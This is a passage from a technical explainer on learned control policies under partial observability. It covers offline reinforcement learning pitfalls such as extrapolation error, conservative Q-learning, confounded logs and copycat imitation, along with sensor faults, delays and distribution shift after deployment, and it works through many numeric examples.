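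Doyle's example is a worst case, chosen to show that an optimal controller can be fragile. Lee and colleagues call their own version contrived, but note that similar sensitivity occurs in plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Venkataraman and Seiler's second test, on a simplified flexible aircraft, suggests that a learned policy's robustness may depend heavily on luck. In 25 searches without random gains, the learned policies had control costs 4% to 18% above the optimum. The most fragile policy tolerated gain changes of only about 1.3%, while the most robust tolerated gains from 0.76 to 1.31. The reward did not measure this difference, so the team had to test the margins separately to find it.

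### Hard problems in the worst case

In an LQG problem with a known model, a computer finds the optimal policy almost at once. For POMDPs in general, finding it can be impractical even with a perfect model, because the best action may depend on the whole history and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Theorists generally believe that no fast algorithm can solve all such problems, but many practical POMDPs are far easier than the hardest cases.

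Learning without a model can also require a very large number of samples. In *Designing Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Liang and Shroff study a learner that can inspect some features of the state at every step but never all at once. They prove that on some problems, any algorithm needs on the order of $A^H/\epsilon^2$ samples to come within $\epsilon$ of the best score, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. With two actions and 20 steps, $A^H$ is about a million.

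The proof uses four hidden states, two good and two bad, each described by two features. Every value of a feature occurs in one good state and one bad state, so inspecting one feature never shows whether the state is good. The system also moves at random within the good pair and within the bad pair, which prevents the learner from combining inspections from different steps. Only the final reward differs, and only slightly, so the learner has to try one sequence of actions after another, although someone who knew the model could write down the best sequence immediately.

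Privileged information from a simulator can make learning tractable. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happens when the learner sees the full state after each run, although planning can still be hard.

### Policies without memory

Designers can simplify the search for a policy by basing its actions on only the latest observation. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. The argument applies to a shuttle that must travel back and forth on a rail without a sensor to show which end it is at. A command toward the opposite end moves the shuttle and earns one point, while a command toward the end it is already at presses it against the stop and loses one point.

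A memoryless policy receives the same observation at every step. If it always gives the same command, it earns a point at most once, then loses one at every later step. If it chooses at random, it averages zero points. A policy that remembers its last command can alternate commands and earn a point at every step after the first. Multiplying all the points by 1,000 makes the gaps between these policies 1,000 times larger, so the loss has no general limit.

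The example also shows that a little memory may be enough. A policy could solve the shuttle problem if it received its own last command as an input, as InnoCube's network does. The loss was more ordinary in the valve example, where ignoring the earlier reading raised the expected cost from about 0.8 to 1.0.

### Cases that are easier to learn

Some structure in the problem can remove the exponential growth. Shi and colleagues identify two such cases and apply their results to choosing wireless channels. In the first, the features that the learner does not inspect still produce noisy readings, which differ enough between states to tell the states apart statistically. In the second, the features change independently of each other. In the first case, the learner's average shortfall per run declines in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ runs, and the bound no longer grows exponentially with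 the number of steps. It still grows exponentially with the number of features, and the guarantee weakens as the noisy readings become harder to tell apart.

Linear plants are also easier if they are stable without control. In *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020) estimate a model from recorded inputs and outputs, then design a controller that stays stable for every plant within the estimated error $\epsilon$ of that model. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the relative increase in cost over the optimum is at most $M\epsilon$, where the constant $M$ depends on the plant. Earlier work found the same proportional growth for controllers that measure the full state. If designers treated the estimated model as exact, the extra cost would shrink with the square of the error, but stability would not be guaranteed.

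The catch is the constant. Lee and colleagues derive a lower limit on the extra cost of any fixed linear controller learned from $N$ recorded runs. When $N$ is large enough, it is

$$\frac{1}{4N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(H\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}\right),$$

where $H$ measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in the model, and $\mathcal{I}$ measures how much each run reveals about the plant's unknown parameters. The limit is a worst case over plants very close to the one in question, and feeding the learner a longer history does not avoid it. In their version of Doyle's example, the sensor noise variance and the penalty on control share one value, $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the optimal cost approaches a constant, but the limit on the extra cost grows as $\sigma^{-3/2}$. Reducing both the noise and the penalty by a factor of 100 therefore calls for about 1,000 times as much data. The sensitivity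 $H$ grows at the same rate in a variant whose plant is stable without control, so stability alone does not keep the data requirement small.

A sensor that allows better control can also make the plant harder to learn from data. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, a design parameter sets how strongly the sensor responds to one of two state variables. A stronger response lowers the optimal cost but makes the recorded data less informative about the unknown part of the plant. A team with few recorded runs should therefore choose a weaker response than a team with many.

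## What goes wrong when a policy is learned from recorded operation?

A learner tends to overestimate what commands missing from the log would achieve. It can also misjudge commands that occur in the log thousands of times if the log omits the circumstances in which they were issued. Both problems can occur even if the plant has not changed since the recording.

### Overestimating untried actions

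Many methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ toward the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The reward and the next state come from the log, but the maximum is taken over all actions, including those never tried in $s'$. For example, if a thermostat never opened a heating valve beyond 60%, the network still produces a value for opening it fully by extrapolating from smaller openings. That value may be too high or too low, but the maximum tends to select values that are too high. If ten untried actions are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest estimate averages about 1.5.

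The error then spreads backward. An inflated target raises the estimate for a recorded action, and that estimate enters the target for the step before. If the maximum adds an error of $\delta$ at every step, the total approaches $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $99\delta$ when $\gamma=0.99$. The policy also learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. As Levine and colleagues explain, an online learner would try such an action, receive a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate, but an offline learner never receives that reward. Researchers call the result extrapolation error.

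More data of the same kind may not improve the policy. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which a standard algorithm learned to control a simulated running robot from fixed datasets of several sizes. Performance improved at first, then fell sharply as training continued and the value estimates deteriorated. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the fall, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Unmodified Q-learning works well on some datasets, though. One team used it to train an effective robotic grasping policy from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further training on the robot still improved it considerably.

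### Coverage

Coverage is how well the recorded data include the states and actions that the new policy will reach. One common measure is the concentrability coefficient,

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the new policy would meet state $s$ and take action $a$, and $d^\beta(s,a)$ is how often that combination occurs in the log. If a policy would spend 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the log, the coefficient is at least 100. For a policy that opens the heating valve fully, it is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results in which the amount of data needed grows with this coefficient. When it is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the recorded policy without further assumptions.

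Even a long log can leave out many states and actions. If a controller always responds to the same readings in the same way, ten years of operation may produce no evidence about how other responses would work. Once deployed, a learned policy that acts slightly differently from the logged controller gradually takes the plant into states missing from the log, where its commands are untested.

### Conservative learning and its price

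Conservative methods deliberately undervalue unfamiliar actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual update. Their method, CQL, looks for the function $Q$ that minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

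Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log, and $y$ is the target above with the policy's choice in place of the maximum. The first expectation lowers the values of actions the policy tends to choose, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. Where the policy's action distribution matches the log's, the two terms cancel. Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Estimates for individual actions can still be too high. With more data, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough.

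Conservative Q-learning (CQL) may reject good actions because they were rare in the recorded data. In a one-step problem with otherwise exact estimates, it reduces the value of always taking action $a$ by $\alpha(1/\pi_\beta(a)-1)$, where $\pi_\beta(a)$ is the fraction of the time that operators took it. Suppose they took an action worth 10 points 90% of the time and one worth 14 points the other 10%. With $\alpha=0.5$, CQL values the two at about 9.9 and 9.5, and chooses the worse one. More data in the same proportions would not change this choice, but a smaller $\alpha$ could.

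*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows a related effect on two simulated robots. CQL's performance dropped as the share of random actions in the data grew, even though the rest of the data came from an expert. CQL penalizes a policy for departing from the recorded actions, and this penalty is less useful when most of those actions are poor.

Designers can also choose how to define staying close to the log. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) connects several existing methods through one adjustable number. At one end, the policy may choose any action that occurs in the data, however rarely, and at the other it mostly imitates the recorded behavior. The paper's algorithm, ACPO, adjusts the number during training, often tightening the constraint early on, while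 the value estimates are poor, and loosening it later.

### Tests on near-real industrial data

Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) built the seven simulated tasks in *NeoRL-2* around difficulties they had met when applying offline reinforcement learning in industry. The tasks include a water pipeline with a long delay, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient who eats at random times, a rocket landing in wind and a nuclear fusion device. Most of the datasets have 100,000 training samples, but the fusion dataset has only 2,000 because real experiments would be expensive. Deterministic controllers of middling quality produced the data, so the logs lack the random variation in actions that helps a learner compare them.

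A score of 0 matches random commands, and 100 matches a good policy that learned by interacting with the simulator. Gao and colleagues found that in most tasks, the offline methods did not significantly outperform the controller that had produced the data. Han and colleagues later tested ACPO on the same benchmark and compared it with published results:

| Policy | Insulin dosing | Running robot with a safety limit | Total for seven tasks |
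|---|---|---|---|
| Controller that produced the log | 73.9 | 73.6 | 426.2 |
| Plain imitation | 75.1 | 70.2 | 435.0 |
| CQL | 11.0 | 71.2 | 396.7 |
| TD3+BC (value learning plus imitation) | 74.2 | 68.6 | 448.6 |
| RAMBO (learns a model of the plant) | 10.8 | −422.4 | −266.3 |
| ACPO | 94.9 | 67.1 | 512.2 |

CQL scored lower in total than the recorded controllers, and far lower on insulin dosing, so a conservative method can still produce a much worse policy than the one it learned from. ACPO's total is 20% above the recorded controllers' total. This improves on the results available in 2025, though it is based on three training runs per task and varies widely between tasks. *PIQL* (2025), an earlier method from the same group, also beat the benchmark's published methods in total and on four of the seven tasks.

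Han and colleagues compared eight learned policies on a running-robot task with a safety limit, and none beat the controller that produced the recorded data. A single violation of the limit ends the run with a large penalty. Gao and colleagues designed the data to contain no violations, as is common in industry, so a learner cannot find out from it where the limit lies. Operators should therefore give the learner any safety limits they know about.

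Some methods do without explicit conservatism and try to adapt to an uncertain plant instead of avoiding whatever is unfamiliar. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that one such Bayesian-inspired method averaged 64.7 on walking and running tasks from the earlier NeoRL benchmark, compared with 56.1 for CQL and 73.3 for the best conservative method.

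### Estimating a policy's value from a log

Gao and colleagues can score a finished policy by running it in their simulators. A plant owner who has only a log must estimate how well the policy would do from another controller's data. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that resemble what the new policy would have done. For $n$ runs with total rewards $R_i$, the estimate is

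$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)R_i.$$

The product makes the estimate unreliable for long runs. Suppose that operators tossed a coin to choose between two commands at each of a run's 20 steps, and that the new policy is deterministic. Only about one run in a million matches the new policy throughout, and the estimate depends entirely on those runs. If the old controller was also deterministic, no recorded run matches a policy that would have acted differently. Levine and colleagues conclude that the method suits policies that deviate only a little from the recorded one.

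Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product by learning a value function for the new policy from the log, using that policy's choice of action in each target. Where coverage is poor, it again relies on extrapolation. In their basic forms, both methods also assume that the log records everything that influenced both the operators' choices and what happened next.

### A pump fault that the log omits

A made-up pump shows what can happen when that assumption fails. On 20% of days the pump has a fault, which operators can hear but do not log. They open a bypass on 90% of fault days and on 10% of normal days, which gives four kinds of day:

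| Pump | Bypass | Share of days | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Open | 18% | 30% |
| Faulty | Closed | 2% | 80% |
| Normal | Open | 8% | 5% |
| Normal | Closed | 72% | 2% |

The log contains only the bypass setting and any damage. Its damage rates are

$$P(\text{damage}\mid\text{open})=\frac{0.18\times0.30+0.08\times0.05}{0.26}\approx22\%,$$

$$P(\text{damage}\mid\text{closed})=\frac{0.02\times0.80+0.72\times0.02}{0.74}\approx4\%.$$

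Opening the bypass looks dangerous in the records because operators usually open it when the pump is faulty. If a policy chose the setting without regard to the fault, the pump would be faulty on 20% of days under either setting. Always opening the bypass would then lead to damage on $0.2\times30\%+0.8\times5\%=10\%$ of days, and never opening it would lead to damage on $0.2\times80\%+0.8\times2\%=17.6\%$.

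A policy learned from the log without accounting for what the operators heard keeps the bypass closed. Its predicted damage rate is 4% of days, but the actual rate is 17.6%, compared with 8.8% under the operators. Imitating the operators doesn't solve the problem, because a policy without sound data can copy only how often they opened the bypass. Opening it at random on 26% of days, as often as they did, results in damage on 15.6% of days. The best policy without the missing information always opens the bypass, but still does worse than the operators. With a microphone that reliably detected the fault, a policy could reduce damage to 7.6% of days.

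The log has good coverage, with both settings on many days. Conservatism makes matters worse, since CQL's penalty is about eight times as large for always opening the bypass as for always closing it. A longer log would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of the same two damage rates, 22% and 4%. A plant with no hidden fault would produce the same log if opening the bypass itself caused damage on 22% of days, closing it led to damage on 4%, and operators opened it at random on 26% of days. The right policy for that plant is to keep the bypass closed. No algorithm can tell from the log alone which plant produced it. To find out, the owner would have to record what the operators hear, or open the bypass at random on some days.

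A conventional controller can cause the same problem. Many controllers add up past errors to compensate for a lasting disturbance, such as an open window in a heated room. If the learner's input includes only the current temperature, this running sum is a hidden influence on the recorded commands, and it carries information about the window. Adding enough past readings and commands to the input can remove this kind of confounding because the controller used no other information, but it cannot recover unrecorded information, such as a sound that a human operator heard.

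### Limits on what confounded data can show

Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, prove how large the resulting error can be. In runs of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a policy's value lies between 0 and $H$. They construct pairs of systems that produce identical logs but give the same new policy values that differ by $2\varepsilon H$. Any estimate based on the log must therefore be wrong by at least $\varepsilon H$ in one of the two systems. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $H=100$, that is at least 5 points out of 100, even with unlimited data.

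A sensitivity parameter $\Gamma$ limits how strongly the hidden factor influences the recorded actions. Knowing the factor may multiply or divide the odds that operators take an action by at most $\Gamma$. When $\Gamma=1$, the operators ignore the factor. When $\Gamma=1+\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is small, the unavoidable error can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon H$, while Kausik and colleagues' methods guarantee an error of at most order $\varepsilon H^2$. With no limit on $\Gamma$, the error can be of order $H$, which makes the estimate almost worthless.

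These guarantees assume that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, but a real pump fault would probably last for days. Kausik and colleagues show that when a hidden factor persists, fitted Q-evaluation can be wrong by order $H$ even if the operators knew nothing about it. If the factor stays fixed throughout each run, as an unrecorded difference between two batches of pumps would, a learner with enough data can avoid this error by grouping runs that behave alike and evaluating the policy in each group.

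If $\Gamma$ is known, the log gives a range of possible values for each policy instead of a single estimate. In the pump example, the odds of opening the bypass are 9 to 1 on fault days and about 0.35 to 1 overall, so $\Gamma$ is about 26. The formulas that Kausik and colleagues use then give a damage rate of 6% to 78% for always opening the bypass and 3% to 28% for never opening it. These ranges contain the true values, but they overlap, so they do not show which policy is better. An engineer who assumed $\Gamma=2$ would get 14% to 39% for always opening it and 3.6% to 5.2% for never opening it. Neither range contains the true value, and the comparison clearly favors the wrong policy. $\Gamma$ cannot be determined from the log, so someone who knows how the operators work has to judge it.

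Steier advises practitioners with poor coverage to report intervals instead of trying to improve the policy, and to postpone deployment until they have more data. This is sound advice for extrapolation error, but the pump log would pass a coverage check, and an interval that allows only for sampling error would narrow around the wrong value as data accumulated. Where operators may have known more than the log records, the interval should also allow for a plausible range of $\Gamma$.

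### Learning from proxies

Sometimes the log contains indirect traces of the hidden factor, called proxy variables. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which these proxies are enough to learn a good policy. In the simplest version, the current and previous observations are the two proxies for the hidden state.

Suppose that the pump log also includes a vibration alarm and an earlier temperature alarm. Each sounds on 70% of fault days and 20% of normal days, independently once the pump's condition is given, and the operators ignore both. On bypass days with a temperature alarm, the vibration alarm sounds 64% of the time and damage follows 27% of the time. On bypass days without one, the figures are 43% and 16%. The learner looks for two numbers, $b_1$ for days with a vibration alarm and $b_0$ for days without, that reproduce both damage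 rates:

$$0.644\,b_1+0.356\,b_0=0.272,\qquad 0.429\,b_1+0.571\,b_0=0.164.$$

The solution is $b_1\approx0.45$ and $b_0\approx-0.05$. These are not probabilities, since one is negative. Lu and colleagues call a function of this kind a bridge function. The vibration alarm sounds on 30% of all days, so the average over all days is $0.3\times0.45-0.7\times0.05=10\%$, the true damage rate for always opening the bypass. The same calculation for days with the bypass closed gives 17.6%, so the learner has found the better policy without ever observing the fault.

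The method needs several conditions:

- The proxies must depend on the hidden state in the right way. If the operators also responded to false vibration alarms, the calculation would be biased.
- The proxies must carry enough information. With a finite number of hidden states, the probabilities of the readings in each state must be linearly independent. If an alarm sounded equally often on fault days and normal days, the two equations would coincide. If the rates differed only slightly, small sampling errors would cause large errors in the result.
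- The log must cover what the best policy would do, though it need not cover every possible policy.
- The functions that the learner can represent must be rich enough to include the bridge functions.

Under these conditions, the performance gap between the learned policy and the best policy with the same inputs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, so halving the gap takes four times as many runs. Lu and colleagues also handle limited data conservatively, by choosing the policy whose lowest value consistent with the log is highest. The main practical obstacle is that the log cannot fully confirm the first condition, so engineers have to justify it from how the plant and its operators work.

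### Policies that copy their own past actions

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions, without estimating their value. The policy can still mistake a correlation for a cause, a problem that *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified. The misleading input is usually the previous action. Suppose that an operator adjusts a valve in one five-minute cycle out of 50. A policy that receives the last command and repeats it agrees with the log 98% of the time, but it has learned nothing about when to move the valve. In service, the policy receives its own last command and repeats that, so the valve stays where it started. Researchers call this the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar case in which driving policies that receive the vehicle's speed learn that a stopped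 car stays stopped.

A policy with incomplete sensors often needs past readings and commands, as the shuttle that had to alternate its commands showed. But these inputs also make it easy for the policy to learn to repeat its last command. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies this problem in policies that use past observations to make up for incomplete ones. Imitation from a log does not correct the policy when its commands would fail. InnoCube's network also receives its own last command, but it learned in a simulator, where a policy that only repeated itself would have failed to turn the satellite and earned a low reward.

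Engineers can weaken the shortcut during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system whose designers withheld the vehicle's past positions from half of the training examples. It also describes a method that penalizes the policy for relying on information about past actions. The policy may also lose history that it needs.

Interaction is a more general remedy. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that trying the policy in its environment, or asking an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, can resolve the problem. According to bounds given by Levine and colleagues, if a policy errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of recorded situations, its expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\varepsilon$, because each mistake may lead to unfamiliar states and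 further mistakes. If an expert labels the states that the policy reaches, and the policy achieves the same error rate there, the number grows only as $H\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $H=1{,}000$, the policy could fail at every step in the first case but would make about one mistake in the second. Some researchers attribute copycat failures to this shift in states instead of causal confusion, but either explanation is a reason to test the policy in situations that it creates itself.

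Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved because none of the specific fixes has been shown to work for other versions of it. They also describe a version that more data does not remove. In this version, a large robot policy stays fixed while a small module learns to correct it from moments when a human operator takes over. The module is trained to predict the operator's action minus the fixed policy's action. If it receives the fixed policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and Guo and colleagues prove that its training problem is then equivalent to learning the operator's entire action from scratch. The module ends up replacing the large policy after training on only a handful of corrections.

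The paper's solution is to leave the fixed policy's action out of the module's inputs. In a test where a real robot inserted a plug into a socket, the corrected system's success rate rose from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data. The module kept learning during deployment, but the proof does not depend on that, so engineers who train such a correction offline should also leave out the fixed policy's action.

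## What changes after deployment, and why may the policy not notice?

A fixed policy can fail when the plant, the sensors or the surroundings change, even if it was trained on good data. Some changes leave no usable trace in its inputs. Others show up there, but the policy never learned how to respond to them.

### Where changes enter the loop

In the POMDP, wear, payloads and faults change the transition model $T$, and sensor problems change the observation model $Z$. Wind, weather and crowds disturb a plant that otherwise works as before. A change in demand gives the same plant a new target or load.

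| Change | Example | What the policy's inputs show |
|---|---|---|
| Wear or payload | A weakened pump | The same command has a different effect |
| Actuator fault | A jammed valve | An error persists whatever the command |
| Sensor offset or drift | A thermometer that reads 2 °C low | Plausible readings, often with no sign of a fault |
| Sensor failure | A dead pressure gauge | A constant or missing value |
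| Delay | An overloaded data network | Readings respond late to commands |
| Moved sensor | A thermometer now near a window | Different relations between readings |
| Disturbance | A gust of wind | The effect on the plant, once it has begun |
| Demand | A fuller hotel or a new target | The target, if it is an input; otherwise only the effects |

Most of these signs are visible only in several readings and commands taken together, so a policy needs memory to use them. A single pressure reading cannot show that a pump has weakened, because a healthy pump at a lower speed would produce the same pressure.

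### Different conditions, same readings

Aliasing occurs when two hidden conditions produce the same readings but require different actions. Take a heated room, where $x_t$ is the temperature above that outdoors:

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+u_t+d_t,\qquad y_t=x_t+b.$$

Here $u_t$ is the heating, $d_t$ covers other gains and losses of heat, and $y_t$ is the reading of a thermometer with offset $b$. Replacing $x_t$ by $y_t-b$ gives

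$$y_{t+1}=0.9\,y_t+u_t+(d_t+0.1\,b).$$

The readings depend only on the sum in parentheses. A thermometer that reads 2 °C too low therefore gives the same readings as an accurate one in a room that loses an extra 0.2 °C per step through an open window. The room needs more heat if the window is open, but the extra heat makes it 2 °C too warm if the thermometer is wrong.

Neither a longer memory nor test commands help here, because the equation holds for every $u_t$. A sudden offset may be detectable when it starts, because it lowers the reading by 2 °C in one step, which an open window could not do. But a drift of 0.01 °C per day reaches 2 °C after 200 days without a jump. A second, accurate thermometer would show whether the reading is wrong.

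Feedback also hides the problem because the controller brings the reading back to its target. The temperature record then looks normal, and only the heating command remains higher than before. If the training runs included open windows but no faulty thermometers, the policy has learned to treat every low reading as a sign of a cold room.

### Changes in the plant

Feedback can correct for some changes that a policy never identifies. Loettgen, Ceriotti and colleagues (2022), in *Application of deep reinforcement learning for attitude control of a satellite*, trained a network in an ideal simulation to turn a 6 kg satellite to a target orientation within 100 seconds. They tested it on simulated satellites whose mass was distributed differently. The network has no memory and receives no information about inertia, yet its median pointing error stayed near the original 0.12°. If the satellite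 turns slightly too far, the next measurement shows the error and the network corrects it. However, the changes were modest, since the added inertia terms had standard deviations of at most 7.5% of the satellite's smallest moment of inertia.

A jammed actuator is much harder to handle. In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia (2026) tested policies in a simulated Cessna Citation II, a business jet. Each policy had to follow changing targets for pitch, roll and sideslip over 30 seconds. The fixed policies received only the aircraft's rotation rates and the three tracking errors. One, trained with the standard algorithm soft actor-critic, had an average error of 6.3% in normal flight and 71.8% when the rudder jammed at −15° after ten seconds.

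An adaptive version kept this network frozen but added an output layer that continued to learn in flight. Its error with the jammed rudder was 35.7%. The sideslip error remained above 60% in every version because none could move the rudder, so the gain came from better control of pitch and roll. The adaptive version was also more accurate before any fault, with an error of 2.2%, so not all of its advantage came from responding to the jam.

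Icing raised the error of all three fixed policies by less than one percentage point, but the simulated aircraft still lost airspeed and then altitude. The fixed policies receive neither airspeed nor altitude as an input, and none of the controllers could command thrust. A policy can therefore hold the nose at the right angle with almost no indication that the aircraft is sinking.

### Noisy, moved and missing sensors

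The satellite network tolerated a change in inertia but not sensor noise. When Loettgen and colleagues added noise to the simulated gyroscope, the median pointing error rose from 0.12° to 1.64°. Accumulating gyroscope errors make the orientation estimate drift, as on InnoCube, so the satellite can point away from the target while the measured error is zero. The paper does not show how much of the increase came from this drift and how much from the network's own mistakes.

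Training with the same noise made the results worse, even in noise-free tests. Loettgen and colleagues point out that a network without memory cannot average out noise, and that they calculated the reward from the true orientation instead of the measured one. But the network trained without noise had no memory either and did better in the noisy test, so a better policy with the same inputs existed and training with noise did not produce it.

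A policy can also perform worse when its sensors work correctly but have moved. Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, used recorded runs to train policies that calm a simulated chaotic system with eight sensors and four actuators. They shifted the sensors at random, with a standard deviation of about 2% of the system's length, and tested ten new layouts from 20 starting conditions each. Performance dropped significantly. The network received the new positions as an input, but it had not learned how to use them because the positions never varied in training. An ordinary network without this input did even worse.

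When Akhare and colleagues varied the sensor positions during training, the position-aware network performed much better with shifted sensors, both in this system and in simulated flow over a wing. Their recorded data contained the full state, so they could calculate what a sensor at any position would have measured. A plant owner whose log comes from sensors in fixed positions could not do this without a model.

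Sometimes engineers know in advance which sensors will be missing. In *Domain Adaptation of Drag Reduction Policy to Partial Measurements*, Plaksin and Rigas (2025) simulated a simplified vehicle with two air jets that reduce drag. Pressure sensors in the wake behind the vehicle were available during training, but the finished policy could use only sensors on the vehicle's rear. A policy trained directly on past rear readings left significantly more drag than one that used the wake sensors. The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the wake pressures from the last 48 rear readings and fed these reconstructions to the wake-sensor policy, which brought the drag close to the optimum.

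The rear readings therefore contained nearly all the necessary information, but direct reinforcement learning had not produced a policy that used it. The test used smooth, two-dimensional flow at low speed, and past readings may be less informative in the turbulent wake of a real vehicle.

### Sensors that fail during operation

*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov et al., 2026) describes a policy trained to control the shape of the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak, which confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The policy uses up to 114 magnetic sensors. When a sensor fails, the policy receives that sensor's average reading instead, with no flag. On its own, this value looks like an ordinary measurement, so the failure can be detected only by comparing it with the other sensors' readings.

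The team ran simulations with the same 33 sensors disabled as in the real experiments. A policy trained with a random 10% of sensors missing had a mean shape error of 5.4 cm. The error was 4.1 cm after training with a random 30% missing and 3.4 cm after training with exactly these 33 missing. These results suggest that training should match the expected failures, although in a separate comparison, a policy trained with every sensor working had an error of 4.0 cm on the same test. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

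In one experiment on the real tokamak, the policy misplaced the x-point, where the plasma boundary crosses itself, by 6.9 cm, compared with 1.0 and 2.8 cm in two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the machine's raw magnetic readings may have a constant offset. Engineers have calibrated the conventional shape-estimation software to compensate for such an offset, but the policy uses the raw readings. If this explanation is right, the policy was in the same position as the controller with the faulty thermometer.

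Memory can compensate for short gaps in sensor data. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) set one simulated agent's audio input to zero at a random half of all steps. The success rate of a system with a belief-like memory fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, while a simpler system succeeded only 30.9% of the time. These random gaps usually last a step or two, so the memory is rarely far out of date, but a broken sensor may provide no data for hours. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that most earlier studies did not model persistent outages. Another approach is to work out which sensors to ignore, as *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) does in simulations with up to five failed sensors.

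### Late readings

Accurate readings can destabilize a loop if they arrive late. Suppose that at each step a policy removes 80% of the error it measures, but the measurement is $k$ steps old:

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-0.8\,e_{t-k}.$$

With current readings, the error shrinks by 80% per step. With readings one step old, the error oscillates but dies out. With readings two steps old, the oscillations grow because the policy keeps correcting an error it has already removed. A policy that stores its past commands can account for those that have not yet taken effect, provided it has learned how long the delay is.

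*Rocorl* (Yoo, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) addresses varying delays. It trains several low-level policies on outdated observations and a higher-level policy to coordinate them. In the paper's experiments, the combination was more robust to various patterns of sensor updates than several alternatives, including a leading POMDP method.

### Falsified readings

An attacker who can alter sensor readings can look for the most damaging ones, which random faults seldom produce. Good average performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence of security. In the heated room, an attacker who slowly lowered the reported temperature could make the policy overheat the room while every reading stayed on target. An attacker could also hide a real change by making the plant look normal. A policy that relies only on the altered readings may have no way to detect this deliberate aliasing. Independent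 sensors that the attacker cannot reach can expose the deception, and command limits enforced outside the network can reduce the damage.

### Visible changes in the task

Policies also fail after changes that their sensors clearly show. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen fixed policies for simulated robot arms. Most are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The team ran each task twice, with identical actions until the arm approached an object, and then made a single change in one of the runs, such as moving the target, shifting the camera, adding sensor noise or introducing an obstacle.

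Across 8,000 such pairs, the change reduced each policy's success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. With the change, each policy failed between 20.8% and 56.1% of the tasks it completed without the change. Moved objects and altered observations did the most harm, and sensor noise cut one policy's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%. In roughly 90% or more of cases, the policies received a new observation after the change, so they usually had a chance to respond.

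Many of these policies choose several movements at once and carry them out before using another image, so the arm may keep moving toward a target's old position after the target has moved. Outdated plans are only part of the problem, because when Zhang and colleagues varied the interval between observations on 800 of the pairs, changes to the scene lowered success at every interval they tried. Some changes, such as a new obstacle, may also make the task harder for any controller. Vision-language-action models learn largely from demonstrations, so the losses may differ in size for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

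### How the loop amplifies errors

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a quadratic bound on how much more an imitating policy can cost than the expert it copies. If each step costs at most 1, the extra cost over $H$ steps is at most on the order of $\min\{H,\varepsilon H^2\}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the situations the expert encounters.

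*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with a policy that never recovers from its first error. The probability that this error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the policy then pays for all $H-t+1$ remaining steps. Its expected cost is

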